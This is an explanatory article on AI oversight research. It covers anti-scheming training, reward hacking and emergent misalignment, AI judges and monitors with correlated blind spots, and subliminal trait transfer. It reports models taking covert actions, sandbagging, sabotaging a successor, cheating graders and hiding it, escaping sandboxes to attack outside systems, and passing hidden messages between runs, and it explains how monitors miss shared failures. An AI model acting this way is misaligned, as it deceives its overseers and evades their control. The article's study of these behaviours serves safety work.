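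Sycophancy also persists in other companies' models. In a 2026 analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users may badly want agreement on these subjects, and there is often no answer to check against.

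### Training against covert actions

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training models not to scheme. A model schemes when it appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Researchers cannot observe a model's aims directly, so they counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

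Researchers used a method called deliberative alignment to retrain o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The method teaches a model to read a short set of rules and reason about them before it acts. The rules forbid covert actions, require the model to report any violation, and tell it to refuse and refer the matter to a person if it cannot comply. The training used a narrow set of situations in which a model could gain by secretly breaking a rule. Other researchers then built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, to test whether the improvement carried over to problems such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance.

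| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested, o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested, o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Deception in conversations typical of ChatGPT | 31.4% | 14.2% |

After retraining, covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but deception only halved in the conversations typical of ChatGPT, where a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the reductions are not directly comparable, and the company does not fully understand why the drop in deception was smaller.

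One possible reason is that the models had become more likely to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that when o3 had to grade a record of its own deliberate underperformance, it sometimes graded honestly only because it had correctly inferred that it was being tested. The researchers also edited o3's written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they added them, so recognising a test does change behaviour.

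The figures in the table limit how much of the improvement these remarks can explain. Suppose that every retrained run in which a model mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action. Stated recognition would then account for this share of the fall:

$$\text{o3:}\quad \frac{4.5}{13 - 0.4} \approx 36\% \qquad\qquad \text{o4-mini:}\quad \frac{5.5}{8.7 - 0.3} \approx 65\%$$

The assumption is very generous, so most of o3's improvement and at least a third of o4-mini's must have another explanation. However, the calculation covers only what the models wrote down, and a model may respond to signs that it is being tested without mentioning them. The share of the improvement due to such signs could therefore be larger, and nobody has measured it.

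The retraining was also not the main reason that models recognise tests. When OpenAI separately trained a model only to make it more capable, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, so the measurements would have become less reliable even without the retraining.

Penalising bad behaviour that a monitor detects can teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI points out that a model that has stopped misbehaving and one that hides it better look the same from outside, so its researchers relied on the models' written reasoning to tell them apart. That reasoning is useful evidence only as long as developers do not train models to make it look good, and OpenAI urged other developers not to.

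The researchers also tested anti-scheming training on a version of o4-mini that they had deliberately trained to sabotage its successor. The sabotage training had also made the model more likely to take covert actions unrelated to that goal. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, but a determined search still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. The researchers had not trained the model to resist retraining, and a model that did resist might be harder to correct.

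In another test, researchers gave the retrained o4-mini more training in skills such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, and it began to treat the rules slightly more like suggestions in its reasoning. Developers often continue training a model after a safety fix, so they need to repeat the tests when training ends. The method probably made both models more honest, but Apollo Research concluded that it would not be enough for future models.

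### Reward hacking and ordinary safety training

Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program may write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's coding exercises then misbehaved in unrelated situations, and in some cases sabotaged AI safety research.

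This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. The usual explanation is that the text models first learn from links cheating with bad character in general, so training that rewards cheating also strengthens other bad traits.

Anthropic's researchers first tried ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in chat conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the Anthropic paper, misbehaviour fell to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. The training had corrected the model in the kind of situation it covered, so a company that tested only with chat questions would have concluded that the model was repaired.

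Changing the training instructions worked better. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheats, but cheating no longer contradicts its instructions, so training does not reinforce a general habit of disobedience. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Inoculation prompting does not make the model solve the exercises honestly, so developers still have to find and repair the ones that reward cheating.

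### Attempts to reproduce the results

Independent researchers have reproduced parts of Anthropic's results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained an openly available model with 70 billion parameters on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong so that honest solutions would fail. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned. Models that cheated under instructions that permitted it scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that never learned to cheat.

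Other attempts found less misalignment to remove. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained four open models and found that they consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned. Even the worst models trained with hints about the cheats misbehaved in only about 4 to 6% of cases, averaged over all the tests. Inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit, and the instruction that openly encouraged cheating was associated with the most misalignment. The researchers acknowledged that they had too little data to say much about inoculation prompting, which is fair, since a remedy's effect is hard to detect when there is so little harm to remove.

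*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that sometimes found new ways to cheat on unfamiliar tasks but did not become broadly misaligned. How far cheating spreads into other misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on the model and the training.

### Faults that return with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues suspected that common remedies hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmful examples, such as code with undisclosed security flaws, and applied three remedies. They then asked the models ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue that resembled the training. For models trained on the flawed code, the cue was a request to format the answer as code.

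| Remedy and model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing harmful examples (20%) with harmless ones (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards (GPT-4o) | Close to zero | 0.41% |
| Instructions that permit the behaviour (GPT-4.1) | None with a similar or opposite instruction | 11.6% with the training instruction |

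The third row comes from an experiment in which the model learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with instructions to do so.

Follow-up training worked best, though it still left a fault that ordinary questions almost never reveal. Mixing harmless examples with harmful ones was much worse. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

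The cues that trigger bad behaviour can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 partly on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with a remedial instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The models almost never called themselves Hitler when given a formatting cue from the training without the instruction, whereas models trained without the remedy did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was present, the models trained with it did so nearly every time. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A differently worded training instruction caused far less trouble.

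These experiments probably overstate the risk in Anthropic's training. Models in that training learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning, and both features weakened the cues in the experiments. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when it had learned from its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. In a separate model, adding written reasoning to the training examples helped cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reward-based training, and they think the remedies may still be worth using.

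A remedy that works only when a phrase is absent can still be useful, because developers can remove the phrase before release. They cannot control what users write, however. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time when prompted with a sentence that had encouraged cheating during training, and hardly ever without it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that choosing an effective instruction in advance is hard, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

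### A remedy that passed its tests and made things worse

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before anyone trained it on exercises that reward cheating. If that worked, the protection might survive later training that the developer did not control. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents they had written, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses.

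By every direct check, the remedy succeeded. The model described reward hacking favourably, kept doing so when researchers argued with it, and approved more often of its own cheating. Jose and Stastny then trained it on the 103 problems with wrong tests. Its misalignment scores came out between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for cheating models with no remedy at all. If the documents had made no difference, the chance that the four runs with documents would all score above the other five is

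$$\frac{1}{\binom{9}{4}} = \frac{1}{126} \approx 0.8\%$$

The harm probably arose because the documents strengthened a link between cheating and misalignment that the model already had. A second experiment supports this explanation. Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with an unrelated trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, and later training on cheating strengthened that trait as planned. The documents could therefore create a new link, even though they had failed to break the existing one. The study used one model and one set of exercises, and far more documents might break an existing link.

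The result suggests that interviewing a model is an unreliable way to find out whether a remedy worked, because the model's answers before the later training did not indicate how it would behave afterwards.

### Measuring a model that responds to its graders

Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if a model behaves well mainly because someone is grading it. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately produced such a model at Anthropic. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, one of the company's larger models, on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In scored, simulated security exercises, it broke out of its permitted area and attacked outside systems to steal the answers. The version from before this training never did so.

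The same model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or in which no misbehaviour would earn a high score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, so the fault was narrower than the word "misaligned" suggests. But they concluded that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have revealed it, although the model took part in all of their simulated versions of recent real incidents. They consider cheating in training a plausible cause of those incidents, but their simulations cannot prove it.

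Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure how far a model follows its grader, defined as whatever scores or monitors it. They take two copies of a model and train them on artificial documents with opposite contents. For one copy, the documents state that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the reverse. For the other copy, the two preferences are swapped. If *f* is the share of answers in the first style, then

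$$\text{grader gap} = f_{\text{copy told the grader wants it}} - f_{\text{copy told the grader wants the reverse}}$$

A model that ignores both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that always follows the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. A single copy could not distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that expects the grader to want something may assume users want it too.

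Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a run that included no safety training. The gap grew as training went on, while the influence of other authorities stayed small. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended strongly on whether it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. In a separate check on an open model that researchers had trained to cheat, the model's gap on one coding style rose from 33 points to 86.

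An advantage of this method is that a model cannot pass simply by behaving well. But it depends on documents that change what a model acts on, and Jose and Stastny found that documents sometimes change only what a model writes about itself. Højmark and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing the method on models they had trained to please one particular authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time.

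Bacteria that resist a drug in a patient also resist it in a laboratory dish, so a hospital can still trust its test after treatment has begun. Developers can be less sure of their tests of AI models, which may behave well only when they detect a grader, and this problem may be worse in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a tool that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They recommend checking models during training as well as after release, so that developers can see when good behaviour starts to depend on the grader.

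## AI models that judge, monitor and teach other AI models

Models are often trained to earn high scores from another AI model, which has faults of its own. Developers also use these AI judges to compare rival models. Companies use AI models as monitors, which watch a model in use, and as teachers, which write training examples for another model or choose which existing examples to keep.

AI models that judge, monitor or teach other models are trained in much the same way, and on much the same text, as those models. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer correct, and a monitor may overlook the problems caused by the model it watches. A teacher can pass on a trait that nobody can find in the training examples it produces.

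### How often models make the same mistake

Many developers assume that models from different companies make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with the recorded answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by the software platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. Measuring agreement on all the questions would have told them little, because two accurate models agree mostly by being right.

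| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agreed more often than that | 100% | 97.5% |

Even unrelated models could agree more often than chance, because people who write multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers. But the models' origins also mattered. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same basic design about 8 points more often. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew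 of no published connection between them.

Using many models helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. With unrelated rankings, the share would have been

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$$

Part of that gap is legitimate, since good rankings ought to agree in rejecting people who do not fit the job.

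### Judges that favour models like themselves

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, marking another model's answer correct when it matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

A made-up example shows how this happens. A judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80, and a stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm. The judge then awards these marks:

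$$\text{weaker model:}\quad 60 + 0.6 \times 20 = 72$$

$$\text{stronger model:}\quad 80 + 0.6 \times 10 = 86$$

The real gap between the two models is 30 marks, but the judge's marking shows a gap of 14. The stronger model gets no credit for the ten questions that it answers correctly but the judge gets wrong. If developers use these marks as a reward signal, training will push the stronger model towards the judge's mistakes on those ten questions.

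Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether judges also favour similar models made by other companies. They first needed a measure of similarity that accuracy does not inflate, and started from an existing one, error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, given their accuracies. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would by chance both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If they match on 82% of questions, *k* is 0, and if they match on all of them, *k* is 1.

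Their own measure, CAPA, has the same form as error consistency, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement rather than a match. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different options no longer count as disagreeing completely.

Goel and colleagues then had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions in two formats. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key, and tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The average correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since a good model will resemble a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still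 between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, the small Qwen model had answered 41% correctly and the Llama model 51%.

Leaderboards that use AI judges often exclude the judge from the ranking so that it cannot favour its own answers. This does not remove all bias if the judge also favours models that make mistakes similar to its own. Goel and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation. Showing that similarity causes the favouritism would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

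They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. If that trend has continued in the far stronger models released since then, today's best judges add less to one another's opinions than the study's 2024 models did. Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, though, and models may differ more on long pieces of work.

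### What a second monitor adds

The same overlap limits what a company gains by adding a second monitor. Let *p* be the share of problems that each of two monitors misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$\text{both miss} = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the result for unrelated monitors, and the second is the extra overlap. If each monitor misses 10% of problems, the results are:

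| Correlation between misses (*r*) | Problems that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10% |

When two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second monitor catches only about a third of what the first one missed, compared with nine-tenths if their misses were independent. Similarly, a second antibiotic adds little against bacteria that tend to resist both.

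When two monitors miss equally often, *r* is the same number as error consistency. In the 0.6 row, both monitors catch 86.4% of problems and both miss 6.4%, so they match on 92.8%, and

$$k = \frac{0.928 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.6$$

Kim and colleagues found that when two models on Helm are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure cannot be used as *r* in the formula, even though the numbers coincide, because *r* measures how far the models go wrong on the same questions.

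A weaker monitor can be the better second choice if its mistakes are different. One that misses 30% of problems, but whose misses are unrelated to those of the first, leaves

$$0.1 \times 0.3 = 3\%$$

undetected, less than half as much as a second monitor that misses only 10% but has a correlation of 0.6 with the first.

Two dissimilar monitors together produce more false alarms than two similar ones. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, people who check everything that either one flags will check about 2% of harmless cases when the false alarms are unrelated. They will check 1.4% when the false alarms have a correlation of 0.6.

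A single value of *r* is also an average over many kinds of problem. Two monitors may overlook different programming errors and still both miss every case of a new form of cheating, because neither was trained on it. The average would then look reassuring, even though the second monitor adds nothing to the detection of that form of cheating.

### Monitoring millions of records

In four security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

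Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A second AI reader given the same incomplete set would also have missed it.

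Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, all of which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript and working 1,800 hours a year would have needed about 425 years to do the same review.

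This is good evidence that AI monitors make some checks possible at all, but weaker evidence about how much they miss. A reviewer that overlooked half of such incidents would still find all four in one attempt out of 16:

$$0.5^4 \approx 6\%$$

Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it set up the wider search, and a Claude model reviewed the work of other Claude models. If the models share a blind spot, the same incidents would be missing from both lists. The search could also find only incidents in the records it covered. The assessment leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to examine that incident separately.

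False alarms become a problem at this scale even with an accurate monitor. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms to find four real incidents. With a tenth as many false alarms, they would still have had to check about 230 for each incident.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company guards against misbehaviour by the models its own staff use. It separates monitoring records afterwards from preventive measures, such as restricted computing environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block actions. Anthropic judged these safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from known faults, but only somewhat likely to prevent one from an unknown fault that affected a model's behaviour everywhere. The report also includes Claude's review of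 the risk assessment, which would be the part least able to reveal a serious hidden fault in Claude.

In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

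Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. An unfavourable judgement that a company could have suppressed deserves more trust than a favourable one. The reviewers' reason for judging the risk low will also weaken as each new model becomes more capable than the last. Monitoring will have to provide more of the protection just as models get better at the tasks on which monitors judge them.

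### What a teacher adds

Developers want AI teachers because good training examples are expensive to write by hand. A teacher can help even when it is weaker than its student. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. For each pair, they trained the smaller model on a task, had it label examples, and trained the larger model on those labels.

| | Average accuracy |
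|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Larger model after training on those labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model after training on correct answers | 86.3% |

The student, a larger model trained by a smaller one, ended up more accurate than its teacher. Part of the gain came from knowledge the larger model already had, which training brought out, and part came from the teacher. The student scored 42% on test questions that the teacher got right but that the larger model got wrong even when it was trained on correct answers instead. Students also gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. This pattern was weaker but still held after Goel and colleagues allowed for the gap in accuracy.

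A teacher model that resembles its student has less to teach it and is also the kind most likely to pass on a hidden trait.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with it, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure:

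1. The researchers instruct one copy of a model to love cats, for example. This copy is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and delete any output that refers to cats.
3. They train a second copy, without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining examples. This copy is the student.
4. They ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it names cats.

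After this training, students name the teacher's animal more often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in smaller open models.

The meaning of the data does not seem to carry the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the effect disappears when researchers shuffle the numbers within each answer or paraphrase the text. A person or an AI filter that looks for mentions of cats will therefore find nothing to remove. Shuffling is of little use for real training data, though, because it would also ruin a program or an explanation.

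Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see in a simplified form. Let the teacher and the student both start from the same set of adjustable numbers, and let $\delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each part of the output responds to each adjustable number. One small training step towards the teacher's output, of size $\eta$, changes the student by $\eta J^{\mathsf T} J\delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

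$$\delta \cdot \eta J^{\mathsf T} J \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. This guarantees only a general drift towards the teacher, not the transfer of any particular trait. The guarantee also depends on the shared starting point, because a student that started elsewhere would have a different $J$, and the overlap could be positive, negative or zero.

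Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with unrelated starting numbers, which fits this reasoning. Researchers have since disagreed about how firm the limit is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that teacher and student must start alike unless training on similar data gives them the same internal structures anyway. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) claims only that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model. In October 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reported transfer between models that differed in starting numbers, training text, size or design.

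These findings are compatible if a shared starting point makes transfer likely but is not required. Models of different origin may learn enough of the same structure from similar text for transfer to occur, as their shared mistakes on leaderboards also suggest. The October experiments used models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, so the result may not hold for finished products. For now, a developer who picks a teacher model from another family probably lowers the risk but cannot rule it out.

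Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect occurs without LoRA.

Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough, because the student can acquire a related trait instead. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers gave teachers traits such as a preference for the colour emerald, then measured changes in the probability of both the teacher's preferred answer and every other answer. Some students shifted more towards a different answer than towards the teacher's. A developer who knows that a teacher has a fault would need to test its students for related faults too.

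A teacher model can have this effect even if it writes nothing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a variant in which a model instructed to have a trait selects the existing examples that best match its own tendencies. AI filters that clean training data also select examples, so their own traits could shape the data they approve.

### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

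A judge gives the student even less than a filter does, only a score for each answer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a trait can pass through these scores alone. Their students were two small open models with about 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Each student wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, in groups of eight. A judge that Kim and Choi had made fond of one animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list, and training reinforced the lists that scored above the rest of their group.

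Such training changes a student in many ways that have nothing to do with animals, so Kim and Choi paired every run with another in which the judge favoured a different animal. They compared how far the two students' preferences had moved after 80 training steps. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the student's preferences had moved detectably towards its own judge's animal. Six of the 17 used lists of numbers, which contain no letters of the animal's name.

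The route was surprisingly superficial. Judges gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. In the number lists, each animal went with a slight preference for larger or smaller numbers, unrelated to the animal's real size. Telling a judge to hate an animal instead of loving it left much of the number preference in place, so the animal's name mattered more than the judge's attitude toward it.

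A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and in several combinations the student's actual choice of animal hardly changed. The animal accounted for 0.4 to 4% of the judges' total effect on training. The rest was common to both judges, and pairing the runs cancels it out, so the method cannot show whether a fault that all the judges shared also reached the students.

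When Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared, which is strong evidence that the scores carried the trait. They detected no transfer from judges of another model family. Those judges also favoured some lists because of their animal, but not the lists that would have changed the student's preference. Failing to detect transfer here does not prove there was none, because the effect is hard to detect even when judge and student are the same model.

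Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and in some cases the students' answers showed these tendencies too. Commercial training uses much larger models and far more than 80 steps, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade there. Kim and Choi could partly predict which combinations would transfer a trait by checking, before training, whether the judge's peculiar preferences lined up with changes that would give the student that trait.

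## Which historical safeguards carry over to AI oversight

Five safeguards limited the side effects of the historical fixes, or would have if people had used them. Each has a rough equivalent for AI.

| Safeguard | Historical example | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent remedies at once | Combined tuberculosis drugs | Monitors of different origins, along with closed test environments and human inspection |
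| An untouched reserve | Refuges beside Bt crops, reserve antibiotics | Held-out tests |
| Tests for harms other than the target | Host-specificity tests for insects released against weeds | Checks for lost abilities, new dangers and unintended uses before release |
| Rules that can change with the evidence | The Kigali Amendment | Safety policies and laws with regular reviews |
| A narrow remit and a means of removal | Vedalia had the narrow remit; the cane toad had neither | Monitors with few permissions, and older versions of a model to go back to |

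### How AI models differ from pests

Bacteria and bollworms become resistant through random mutations. Training can change an AI model just as blindly, by rewarding whatever gets past a monitor. But a capable model can also identify a safeguard and plan around it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's account of events at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in the company's training and security tests bypassed network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026),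 the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

AI changes faster than pests do, and a handful of companies make the leading models. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that a small defect in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it. But a few companies are easier to regulate than millions of users, as was true of refrigerant makers.

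Other differences make AI easier to correct. A company can restore an earlier version of a model, run thousands of identical copies at once, and repeat a test exactly.

### Several independent remedies

AI companies already combine several safeguards, but these protect less than they seem to if they fail in the same cases, as AI monitors trained on similar text often do.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how older industries overlooked the possibility that failures are linked. Engineers estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying the small chances that each part will fail, then treat the tiny result as zero. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The paper draws on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed hospital patients in the 1980s. These cases show that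 people overestimate layered defences, but because the paper looks only at disasters, it cannot show how often such defences have worked.

The problem applies to evidence as well as to barriers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe ten studies that all suggest a model is not scheming but share an untested assumption. Suppose that the chance of scheming looked even beforehand. Each study would come out favourable for certain if the model is honest, and half the time if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming after ten favourable results is

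$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.1\%$$

Now allow a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten studies would come out favourable whatever the model was like:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

Ninety more studies with the same assumption would leave the figure at 9%. Only a test of the assumption itself could lower it.

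Tuberculosis drugs work well together because they attack the bacterium in different ways. The closest AI equivalent is to combine remedies that work by different means, such as a monitor, a physical break in the network connection and a person who reads a sample of the records. Three monitors, even from different companies, are a weaker combination. Unlike bacteria, a model can search for a gap that all the remedies share, so even a varied combination may fail.

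### An untouched reserve

A refuge slows resistance because its insects breed with the resistant ones. A held-out test does not change the model and only shows whether a remedy works outside the cases developers used to build it. It is closer to a reserve antibiotic, which loses some of its value with each use. A company that tries many versions of a model on the same held-out test and keeps the best is using the test to shape the model.

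Suppose that researchers try 150 worthless methods and measure each one with a standard error of 2 points. The luckiest will typically land about 2.6 standard errors above the truth, which is

$$2.6 \times 2 \approx 5\ \text{points}$$

A fresh test would make that gain disappear.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment that shows what a reserve can reveal. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

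$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by the weak one} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

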